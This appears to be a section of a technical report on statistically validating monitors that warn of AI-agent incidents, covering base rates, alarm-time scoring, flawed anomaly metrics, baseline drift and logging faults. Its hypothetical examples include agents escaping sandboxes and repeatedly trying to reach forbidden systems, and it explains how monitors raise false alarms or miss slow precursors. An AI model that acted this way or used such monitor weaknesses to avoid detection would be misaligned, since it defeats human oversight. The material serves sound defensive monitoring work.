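An invented deployment has 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of which are precursors. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 9 of the 10 precursors, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. Its precision is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate.

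| False-positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |

Better recall hardly improves precision, which would rise only to 1% if the detector caught all ten precursors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.999% of sessions correctly.

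On a laboratory test set with equal numbers of planted incidents and harmless sessions, the same detector would have a precision of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001), or 99.9%. A claim of high precision therefore means little without the proportion of incidents in the data.

Small tests also cannot establish a very low false-positive rate. When a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. Zero false alarms in 10,000 sessions is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day in this deployment. Showing that the rate is below 0.0009% would take about 333,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

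Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouped into events of ten records, that is 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives one false alarm a day and a precision of 66%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a precision of about 2%. With 70% recall and the lower false-positive rate, precision is still 58%. The numbers are assumed, but the same arithmetic applies to AI agents.

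Axelsson wanted at least half of all alarms to be real, and suspected that even this was too lenient. He knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. It is an open question whether this holds for people reviewing AI agents, since a reviewer who can dismiss an alert in ten seconds may tolerate more false alarms.

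His article also shows why a specification should state the denominator of each rate. He defines the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, but elsewhere uses "50% false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false. In the invented deployment above, these two rates are 0.1% and 99.1%.

A second stage of review can improve precision considerably. Suppose a judge model examines the 1,009 alarms and passes on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. People then receive about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 45%, while overall recall falls to 81%. OpenAI's layered monitors follow this general plan. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are as easy for the judge to dismiss as ordinary traffic, although they are the harmless sessions that most resemble misconduct.

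### One vendor's alert rate

Published figures often include the number of flags but not how many were correct. According to Techzine, the software company Codenotary says that AgentMon, a monitoring product it sells, monitors more than three million AI-agent interactions a day in its customers' systems, and that about 7% of them trigger a detection. That is around 210,000 interactions a day, which Codenotary describes as potentially unsafe or non-compliant.

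Techzine does not report what share of the flags anyone confirmed. The categories also range from exposed passwords and attempts to act outside approved limits to excessive token consumption (an agent processing more text than expected) and abnormal retries. A flag for a wasteful agent may be correct without being a warning of an incident. If a person spent one minute on each flag, a day's output would take 3,500 hours to review. The 7% is not comparable with the far lower alert rate of OpenAI's internal monitor, which counted whole conversations and did not check for operational problems.

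### Time under alarm and the Molchan diagram

Some detectors put a whole system on alert for a period, as an earthquake warning does for a region, instead of judging sessions one by one. Counting harmless sessions is the wrong measure for these detectors, because one could catch every incident by keeping the alert on permanently. Earthquake researchers address this problem with the Molchan diagram. *Earthquake Prediction* (2008) traces the diagram to papers that the seismologist G. Molchan published between 1991 and 2002.

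The diagram has two axes. The vertical axis shows n, the share of incidents that the detector missed. The horizontal axis shows τ, the share of time under alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm sits at τ = 0 and n = 1. One that is always on alarm sits at τ = 1 and n = 0. Someone who switched alarms on at random for 20% of the time would expect to catch 20% of the incidents and miss the rest, so chance lies on the diagonal

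n = 1 − τ.

A useful detector falls below that line. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, measure a detector's ability as H = 1 − (n + τ), which is 0 for chance and close to 1 for a detector that catches every incident with almost no time under alarm. Time covered by overlapping windows counts only once in τ. Ten alarms within an hour, each with a 24-hour window, therefore cover at most 25 hours, rather than the 240 obtained by adding the windows together.

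Suppose a detector's alarms cover 20% of the year and catch 5 of 10 incidents. Then n = 0.5, τ = 0.2 and H = 0.3. A binomial calculation shows how often chance would do as well. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) sets out the version by Zechar and Jordan, which adds up the probability of h or more hits among N events:

P(h or more hits) = Σ C(N, k) τᵏ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from h to N.

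The probability of getting five or more hits out of ten by chance is then 3.3%, which passes the usual 5% test. Four hits would fail, because four or more occur by chance 12% of the time. With only three incidents in the year, the detector would have to catch all three, because two or more hits occur by chance 10% of the time. The Corralitos record is an extreme case, with one earthquake and a τ of about 0.7.

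The diagram also shows the effect of lengthening the warning window. Doubling the window may turn misses into hits, but it also increases τ, and H improves only if the extra hits outnumber those expected by chance in the added alarm time. In the deployment with a million sessions, about 1,000 alarms a day would keep a system-wide alert on permanently, so H would be zero. If each alarm applied only to the agent that triggered it, the validator could measure τ in agent-hours instead, and the same alarms might cover a tiny share of the total.

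Measuring alarm time by the clock can mislead when activity is uneven. Suppose a detector is on alarm for all 40 working hours of the week and no others, and 80% of both agent traffic and incidents fall within those hours. By the clock, τ is 24%, n is 20% and H is 0.56, even though the detector only follows office hours. Weighted by traffic, τ is 80% and H is zero. Seismologists make a similar correction. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes weighting each area by its rate of past earthquakes, so that a forecaster gets no credit for raising alarms where earthquakes are common. Molchan and Romashkova warn that uncertainty in those rates makes both H and its statistical significance harder to estimate. An AI operator with three incidents cannot estimate such rates and would have to use traffic instead.

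The binomial test also assumes that incidents are independent. A group of agents that break out together during one evaluation should therefore count as one incident. Otherwise, a single lucky alarm will be counted as many successful warnings.

### Point adjustment and random scores

Research on anomaly detection in time series, such as readings from servers, spacecraft and industrial equipment, has found mistakes in the field's scoring rules. None of the results below comes from monitors of AI agents, but a validator who uses that field's software may repeat those mistakes.

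An anomaly in such data usually lasts for many time steps, and a detector may flag only some of them. In 2018 Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, a rule that credits a detector with the whole anomalous segment if it flags any point inside it. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that an operator alerted to one point can look around it and find the rest of the anomaly.

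The trouble is that the rule treats hits and false alarms differently. One lucky flag can earn a hundred points of credit, while a wrong flag costs only one. If a detector flags a share p of all points at random, the chance that it hits a segment of L points at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

For p = 3% and L = 100, this is 95%. If anomalies make up 5% of the data, the random detector has a precision of 5%, a recall of 3% and an F1 score of 0.04 before adjustment. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and runs from 0 to 1.) After adjustment, the same random detector has an expected recall of 95%, a precision of about 63% and an F1 score of about 0.76.

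In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), adjustment raised the F1 of a set of ordinary predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. Kim and colleagues had already shown in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) that a random anomaly score could match or beat the leading published methods under this rule. Many apparent advances in the field were therefore impossible to interpret.

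The equivalent for an AI monitor would be a 1,000-step agent session in which staff have labelled 100 consecutive steps as misconduct. Crediting the monitor with all 100 steps for one flag is misleading if false alarms are still counted step by step. If the goal is for a reviewer to open the right session, hits and false alarms should both be counted by session. As an alternative, *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests calculating precision before the adjustment. In the example above, precision would stay at 5% and F1 would fall to about 0.1.

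Point adjustment has another flaw for early warning, because a flag on the last step of an anomaly gets as much credit as one on the first. Some later variants credit only flags within the first k steps. This rewards faster detection, but it still measures detection after the anomaly has started, and a warning must come before then.

### What replaced point adjustment

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1 at whichever threshold gives the highest score. It also reports an event-level F1, which treats each anomaly as one event, and a stricter version that requires an alarm within the first five time steps of an anomaly.

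Other researchers have adopted several replacements. PA%K, which Kim and colleagues proposed, gives credit for a whole segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Affiliation scores measure how close in time the detections are to the anomalies. VUS (volume under the surface) averages a detector's performance over many thresholds and over tolerance buffers of different widths around each anomaly. Its two versions are VUS-ROC, which compares recall with the false-positive rate, and VUS-PR, which compares precision with recall.

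*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested these measures by using them to score detectors with no skill, such as random noise and random walks. The main test used 250 series from a public archive, each with one anomaly that typically covered about 0.34% of the data. Lyu counted how often a skill-free detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The result depended on N, the number of random attempts from which only the best is reported.

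| Measure | Share of series fooled by one attempt | By the best of 10 | By the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K (K = 50%) | 2% | 8% | 14% |

All the replacements held up fairly well against a single random attempt, but affiliation and VUS-ROC failed badly when many attempts were allowed. Affiliation is lenient even with one attempt, which typically scores 0.68 out of 1, because it rewards a detection merely for being near an anomaly. VUS-ROC fails because anomalies are so rare. When a long series contains one short anomaly, a random detector's ROC score averages about 0.5 or a little more but varies widely, so the best of many tries can be very high. The PR score can't rise as much because a random detector's precision stays close to the tiny share of points that are anomalous.

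The study is a single-author preprint, and its six real detectors were fairly standard. Lyu checked whether weak real detectors explained the result, but they scored 0.97 or more on the series where random detectors matched them under affiliation and the ROC measures. The pattern varied across five other data collections, and on one of them VUS-PR also reached the 25% level that Lyu had set for calling a measure exploitable. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to disclose N. For an AI monitor, N should include every prompt, judge model and threshold that the team tried before choosing the one it reported.

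Tolerance buffers create a problem much like that of long warning windows. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider buffer can raise a VUS score simply by making lucky hits more likely. The remedy is to subtract the score expected from a random detector:

adjusted score = (V − E[V_random]) / (V_max − E[V_random]).

Here V is the observed score, E[V_random] is the average score of a random detector, and V_max is the score of a perfect one. The formula also works for alarms that cover periods of time. For the earlier detector, which caught 50% of incidents with alarms covering 20% of the year, it gives (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375.

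Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DQE* that many measures give a higher score to a detector that covers one long anomaly thoroughly and misses the others than to one that briefly flags every anomaly. In their example, the first detector had a standard F1 score of 0.33 and the second 0.05, although most operators would prefer the second. They also show that several measures give the same score to one continuous false alarm and to many scattered ones of the same total length, although the scattered ones would interrupt staff far more often. Their own measure counts an anomaly as caught if any detection overlaps it, and scores nearby detections and distant false alarms separately. But its near-miss formula does not distinguish early detections from late ones, so an alarm ten minutes before an anomaly begins scores the same as an equally long alarm ten minutes after it ends. This is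 a serious flaw for early warning, and a plain table of lead times would be more informative.

### Documented error tolerances

A specification should also set limits on errors, or its writers can call almost any result a success. Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations set and document tolerance bands for false positives and false negatives, and record how many of each occur. They give no numbers and describe their guidelines as starting points rather than final specifications.

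An operator can base the false-positive limit on how many alarms its staff can review. Five reviewers who can each examine 40 alarms a day can handle 200. With a million sessions a day, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.02% or lower. If traffic doubles, the limit has to fall to 0.01% to keep the workload the same, so it is safer to document both the rate and the daily number of false alarms.

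A limit on false negatives is much harder to check, because an operator can count only the misses it later discovers. Measured recall is also uncertain when there are few incidents. If a detector catches 9 of 10 known incidents, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Ten incidents are therefore too few to verify a requirement of "at least 90% recall". The operator should record the counts as well as the percentage, and how it discovered each miss.

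Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to recalibrate thresholds and baselines at regular intervals and after major changes, such as a model update, and to log and validate each decision. Recalibrating is sensible in operation but complicates validation, because a detector with a new threshold has to be scored as a new detector, without credit for the previous version's hits. The validator should therefore report results separately for each version, or specify the recalibration procedure in advance and test it as a whole.

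## Baseline changes that look like precursors

Baseline drift can make harmless sessions set off alarms. If an incident happens to follow, the extra alarms look like a warning. The noise baseline at Corralitos shifted repeatedly within 21 months. AI operators change their models, prompts and tools far more often than the Stanford team changed its amplifiers, so their baselines have more chances to shift.

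### How a small change multiplies false alarms

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean. If the mean then rises by d of the old standard deviations and the spread grows by a factor s, the false-positive rate becomes

1 − Φ((3 − d) / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

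| Change since the baseline period | False-positive rate | False alarms per million harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 1,350 |
| Level up by half a standard deviation | 0.62% | 6,210 |
| Spread 1.5 times larger | 2.3% | 22,750 |
| Both | 4.8% | 47,800 |

The wider spread does more damage than the shift in level. It is also easier to overlook, because a chart of daily averages would not show it. A threshold set at a percentile of past scores has the same weakness, although the exact multiples will differ.

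A slow trend has the same effect as a shift in level, but gradually. If the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, the change is too small to notice from one day to the next, but the false-positive rate reaches 0.62% after 50 days and 2.3% after 100.

Daily and weekly cycles cause false alarms when the baseline covers only part of the cycle. Suppose scores average two standard deviations higher in working hours than at night, and the detector flags sessions more than three standard deviations above the baseline average. With a baseline built from night sessions, it would flag about 16% of harmless daytime sessions. Pooling day and night sessions in equal parts removes most of those alarms, but a night session would then have to score 5.2 standard deviations above the night average to be flagged.

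A fall in the baseline level is the hardest change to notice, because people seldom investigate a drop in alarms. If the mean drops by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate falls to 0.02%, and a precursor has to be half a standard deviation larger to cross the threshold.

### Causes of drift in AI traffic

Each common cause leaves a different trace, and each has a record that can confirm it.

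| Cause | Typical trace | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Abrupt change across many task types at once | Model identifier stored with each session |
| Edited system prompt | Abrupt change within one product, often in reply length or style | Dated versions of the prompt |
| New tools | New kinds of command, with more errors and refusals at first | List of tools available in each session |
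| Longer tasks | More events per session, but the same number per step | Step counts and session times |
| New customers | Wider spread overall, with existing accounts unchanged | Account start dates |
| Product launch | Jump in volume, then a partial decline and a new weekly cycle | Launch calendar and traffic by product |

The operator's own records may not be enough when another company supplies the model. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it hard to keep up with rapid vendor releases and to ensure they could monitor new features before switching them on. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023 in which developers using GPT-4 reported changes in coding style and instruction following, although OpenAI had announced no update. By its account, news of the change came from developer forums about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.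 It recommends tracking the distribution of reply lengths and the similarity of new replies to old ones, since ordinary error rates stay normal.

Changes to the documents an agent consults can also change its behaviour. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical legal agent whose document index fills with outdated case law after a faulty refresh. The agent starts citing superseded rulings although its model and prompt have not changed. The paper proposes keeping records that include index versions, refresh times, approvals for prompt changes and "fingerprints" that show when a vendor has altered a model or tool.

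Longer tasks raise the number of alarms because each session has more steps that could trigger one. If each harmless step has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 10% of 100-step sessions will contain at least one flag, compared with 63% of 1,000-step sessions. Scoring events per step removes much of this effect.

A change in the mix of work can move the average even when no type of work has changed. If short tasks average one retry and long tasks six, raising the share of long tasks from 10% to 30% lifts the overall mean from 1.5 to 2.5. Real groups can differ widely. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding sessions from Claude and Codex, the growth in agents' working context equalled 16.8% of the new text they received for one provider and 35.9% for the other, so a baseline for context growth built on one provider's agents would fit the other's badly.

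*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of this problem on an AI safety system. The paper's monitor compared recent scores from a harmful-prompt classifier with a stored reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 4.3% on uniform harmless traffic. The rate rose to 23.4% on a harmless mixture that also included general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

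Creative writing caused most of the trouble. The classifier wrongly scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those before the test, so unfiltered traffic might have disturbed the monitor even more. The experiment used one classifier and 3,768 prompts, fewer than planned, and Leong calls it exploratory. Resetting the threshold also makes real changes harder to detect, because it broadens the definition of normal.

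### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic documented several overlapping changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. They concerned the quality of the agent's work, and Anthropic does not report any effect on incident detectors. But the changes altered the behaviour that such detectors measure, and their dates are unusually clear.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes of the reports. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent therefore lost its record of why it had acted, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it instructed the agent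 to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April after finding that it hurt coding quality.

A detector that counted repeated actions might well have raised alarms during the second episode. The repetition occurred only in sessions with a long pause, which would have been the best clue, but an average over all sessions would have diluted it. Anthropic says the three changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each affected different traffic on a different schedule. At first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its staff often used different builds from the public, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

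A 30-day baseline ending on 20 April would have mixed five configurations (lower effort alone, lower effort with the bug, the bug alone, neither, and the new prompt), so no single definition of normal fits that month.

Anthropic released the shorter-reply instruction and a new model, Opus 4.7, on the same day, so dates alone could not show which one caused the last change. To separate their effects, the company removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, suggesting that the prompt was the cause. Several weeks of earlier testing had not detected the drop.

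An update that coincides with a change in an agent's behaviour may not have caused it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first. She linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning. An engineer on the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's later account supports many of the symptoms she found, though InfoQ notes that the account does not verify every claim. The shift could therefore be real even if the update did not cause it.

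### Separate baselines and fixed requests

The simplest remedy is to compare each session only with similar ones. The operator records the model version, prompt version, available tools and task type for every session, then calculates a separate mean, spread and threshold for each group. This assumes that behaviour within a group is stable and that each group is large enough. At a false-positive rate of 0.135%, about one harmless session in 741 crosses the threshold, so estimating that rate to within about 20% takes roughly 18,500 sessions. Three models, four prompts and six task types would make 72 groups and require about 1.3 million sessions, so most operators will have to merge some groups.

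A new model version has no baseline of its own. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a framework for managing agents that would suspend an agent after a model release, discard the old baseline and build a new one before allowing the agent back. It argues that the outdated baseline could produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. A less disruptive option is to release the new version gradually and assign sessions at random to the old or new model. Both then receive similar work on the same days, so differences between them are unlikely to come from changes in customers or timing.

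Operators can also send a fixed set of requests to both versions. *RADE* (2026) measures the change as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

the share of requests x for which the outcome differs, where g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or escalating to a person. Language models vary from run to run, so D needs a comparison between two runs of the same version. If 8% of outcomes change between versions but 5% change when the old version runs twice, most of the difference is ordinary variation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running each item several times and storing the results with the model and prompt versions.

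If live scores rise but the fixed requests give the same results as before, a change in traffic is the more likely cause. But the test covers only the requests in the set, and *RADE* warns that D misses content changes that don't alter the type of outcome. A nonzero D doesn't necessarily mean a failure, since an update may improve the outcomes.

Separate baselines can make a more dangerous model look normal, as they would have with OpenAI's persistent long-running model. The operator therefore also needs to compare raw levels across versions and decide whether the new level is acceptable.

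### Dating a change with CUSUM

When nobody knows whether or when the baseline moved, a change-point test can look for the date. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small excesses that would be too weak to raise an alarm individually:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the latest standardised score and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. In normal conditions the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. After an upward shift the sum climbs, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h.

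If scores are independent and normal, CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm about once in 900 readings, compared with about once in 740 for a plain three-standard-deviation threshold. After the level rises by one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 readings on average to raise an alarm, while the plain threshold takes about 44. The last reading at which the CUSUM sum was zero gives a rough start date for the rise, which the validator can look up in the release log.

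CUSUM depends heavily on the stored mean. If the true mean is half a standard deviation above the stored one, the allowance no longer pulls the sum down, and false alarms occur about once every 38 readings. Related sessions, such as many from one customer, also violate CUSUM's assumption of independence.

Leong tested CUSUM on simulated traffic containing a small share of harmful prompts. CUSUM detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts, whereas the KS monitor needed a 20% share for reliable detection. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 prompts, while the KS monitor took 1,421 and caught only 55% of cases. The simulation favoured both methods by starting them exactly when the change began. On the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another. Leong could not reconcile these results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust to such traffic.

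### Tests that can run continuously

Repeated checking creates false alarms even without drift. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day on independent data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data, with every daily batch drawn from the reference data. The population stability index, a common industry measure, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200.

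The population stability index sums (p − q) ln(p / q) over a set of bins, where p and q are the shares of new and reference data in each bin. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n records. For 50 records that average is 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2, so a check of many columns will nearly always find at least one above the alarm level. The data were not AI-agent traffic, but an operator who splits traffic into many small groups could get similar false alarms.

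Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. One family, conformal test martingales, treats the evidence as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that new scores no longer resemble the reference. The test ranks each new score by the share p of reference scores at or below it. If nothing has changed, p averages one half, and a bet that multiplies the wealth by

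1 + η(p − ½)

gains nothing on average, whatever stake η the gambler chose beforehand. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the wealth has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. An operator who waits for a wealth of 100 therefore accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. If scores rose so that every rank was 0.7, a stake of 1 would pass 100 after 26 sessions.

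This guarantee is much stricter than the one CUSUM normally provides. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains that classical change-point methods usually control the average time to a false alarm, so one will eventually occur. At one false alarm per 900 readings, a CUSUM run over a million sessions a day would raise about 1,100 false alarms daily.

The standard martingale adds each new score to its reference. After a change, the reference gradually fills with changed scores, so later ones look typical. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the reference fixed, as does *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026). But a fixed sample describes normal behaviour only approximately, so the method that Liu and colleagues build on deducts a penalty from every bet. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence,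 one standard form of the penalty requires the average rank to move more than 0.043 from one half before the wealth can grow steadily. For normally distributed scores, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations moves the average rank by only 0.028, so detecting that shift would take more than 2,300 reference scores.

This bet also misses the most damaging change in the first table, a wider spread. If the spread widens equally on both sides, high and low ranks both become more common and their average stays at one half. An operator could catch this by running a second test on each score's distance from the median.

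Long runs of normal scores slow detection, because small losing bets use up the gambler's wealth. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method took about nine times longer to detect a change after 4,000 normal scores. They instead divide the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin at different times, so that one starts soon after the change. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal scores, this method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier methods. The experiments used synthetic data and corrupted photographs. The guarantee assumes independent scores from an unchanging distribution, an assumption that AI traffic with a weekly cycle would violate.

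A correct alarm from such a test means only that the scores have changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal martingales do not in general separate harmful changes from harmless ones. When a harmful shift was present from the start, the test had nothing to compare it with and could not detect it. When a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points came soon after the start, only a small fraction of the tests detected it. *WATCH* (2025) proposes weighted martingales that can adapt to some changes in the inputs while still testing for others, but the operator must decide which changes are acceptable.

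Another approach is to track harm directly, which requires labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model. In a question-answering test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. This method raised the alarm at about step 500, and another method did so at about step 530. False alarms stayed below the 15% limit. The monitor detects harm that has already begun, so for early warning it would have to track a labelled behaviour that precedes the incident.

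### Rolling baselines and slow precursors

A rolling baseline recalculates the mean and spread from a recent period, such as the previous 14 days. It relies on recent behaviour being harmless and on a real precursor rising faster than the baseline adapts. Leong recommends a rolling baseline for long deployments where harmless traffic drifts, although the preprint does not compare the alternatives under gradual drift.

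The main objection is that the baseline also adjusts to a slow precursor. Suppose a group of agents normally makes 20 blocked attempts a day to reach forbidden systems, with a standard deviation of 4, and the detector raises an alarm at 12 above the mean. In one case, the daily count rises by 0.5 each day for 40 days, until an attempt succeeds. In another, a harmless new tool raises the count from 20 to 32 overnight, and it stays there.

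| Baseline | Slow climb before an incident on day 40 | Harmless jump to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 | Alarm on day 24 | Alarms on about half of all days until someone resets it |
| 14-day rolling mean | No alarm | Alarms on about half of days at first, 7% after one week |
| 60-day rolling mean | Alarm on day 33 | Alarms on about half of days at first, 7% after 30 days |

(The dates for the climb ignore random variation, and the standard deviation stays at 4 throughout.) Once a steady climb has filled the window, the latest value exceeds the rolling mean by

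b(w + 1) / 2,

where b is the daily increase and w is the window in days. For the 14-day window that is only 3.75 attempts, less than one standard deviation. The climb would have to exceed 1.6 attempts a day before the alarm went off. A longer window catches slower climbs but takes longer to adjust to harmless changes.

Operators usually compromise by keeping a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline. They choose a reference period, check it for misconduct and freeze it. The rolling baseline catches sudden changes, and a separate rule limits how far its mean may move from the fixed one. With a limit of 4 attempts, the slow climb would trigger a review on day 16, 24 days before the incident. Chance would rarely cause this, because a 14-day average of independent readings has a standard deviation of about 1.1. The harmless jump would trigger a review within six days, and staff could check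 whether the extra attempts came from the new tool.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a detector of behavioural drift in AI agents. When a user marks an alert as false, the software adds that prompt to its examples of acceptable activity. Repeated mistakes by users could gradually train the detector to accept misconduct, so the software tests both the original and the proposed examples during each update. The test set contains only 100 synthetic prompts, so it could easily miss a rare kind of failure.

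A matching date in the release log is not enough to justify moving the fixed reference. Staff should first read a sample of the sessions that have become common and check whether the agents are doing anything that staff would have stopped a month earlier. They should also keep the old reference, so that several small updates, each reasonable on its own, cannot add up to a large change that nobody approved.

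## Measurement faults that look like precursors

A fault in the equipment that records or scores the agents can also change a score, even when the agents and their work have stayed the same. At Corralitos, that equipment was a coil, a series of amplifiers and a computer. In AI monitoring, the equivalents are judge models, activation probes and the log collectors that copy records into storage.

Researchers have directly measured faults in judge models and probes, but mostly on essays, research proposals and user prompts rather than records of agents at work. Most of the log faults below are invented examples. The evidence on alarms created by human suspicion comes from hospitals.

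### Faults in the logs

Missing records can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 20 of which fail, and the detector tracks the failure rate, which is normally 2%. When the servers are busy, the log collector saves every failed call but drops half of the successful ones. The log then contains 20 failures among 510 calls, a rate of 3.9%. If heavy load also makes incidents more likely, this artefact will precede them more often than expected by chance. It could therefore pass a statistical test of its timing, even though fixing the collector would remove it.

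Duplicate records usually inflate counts, as in the earlier example of retries recorded twice. They can arise when a collector receives no acknowledgement and resends the batch.

Truncation can make permitted actions look unauthorised. If the collector keeps only the last 50,000 characters of a session, it may cut the opening message in which the user gave permission to delete a folder. The judge model then sees a deletion that nobody seems to have approved. Longer sessions lose more of their openings, so the number of flags rises with session length even if the agents follow their instructions.

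A judge's own output can also end too soon. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) notes that one Gemini model silently used up its output allowance on written reasoning unless the user switched the reasoning off. A judge cut off in this way may never reach its verdict, so the parser, the software that extracts the score, has to substitute a default. A default of "suspicious" raises the number of alarms, and a default of "safe" lowers it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges debate their decisions, and many decisions changed. Without logs of the parser and its fallback values, nobody could tell whether the arguments had caused the changes.

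A lower sampling rate makes a score noisier. Suppose a judge model reviews a random 5% of sessions, and the operator sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the usual daily share of sessions flagged. Cutting the sample to 1% leaves the expected share unchanged but multiplies its standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. The threshold is now 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the share exceeds it by chance on about 9% of days instead of 0.1%.

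Clock errors can make a late alarm look early. If an agent leaves its sandbox at 14:00 and the detector raises an alarm at 14:10, there was no warning. But if the detector's clock is 20 minutes slow, the alarm is stamped 13:50 and appears to give ten minutes' warning. Some collectors record when a message arrived rather than when the event happened, so a backlog makes their timestamps too late. Time-zone mistakes shift records by whole hours, so a lead time of almost exactly one hour for every incident is suspicious.

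Test traffic can contaminate the record of real use, as red-team exercises did with the alerts from OpenAI's internal monitor. If a company runs such exercises before each product launch, and incidents tend to follow launches, the alerts from the exercises will look like precursors. The operator needs to label test traffic when it is created, because identifying it after an incident gives an analyst too much freedom to discard inconvenient alarms. The label should be in a field that the judge model cannot read, so that it doesn't affect the score.

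### Integration defects in an auditing agent

Faults between components can hide the behaviour a monitor is meant to measure. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, studied this with an AI system that checks company accounts. Each run contained ten fictional documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. There were 220 runs. The system checked 100 companies twice, once with a planted error and once without, and another 20 companies once, without an error. The errors included wrong totals, mismatched quantities and impossible dates, and ranged from easy to very hard to detect.

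The system had two known integration defects. One component read every document as an invoice, and another, meant to compare documents, received none. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. One check of the extracted data accounted for 10,057 of them, about 46 per run. The findings looked the same whether or not a run contained a planted error.

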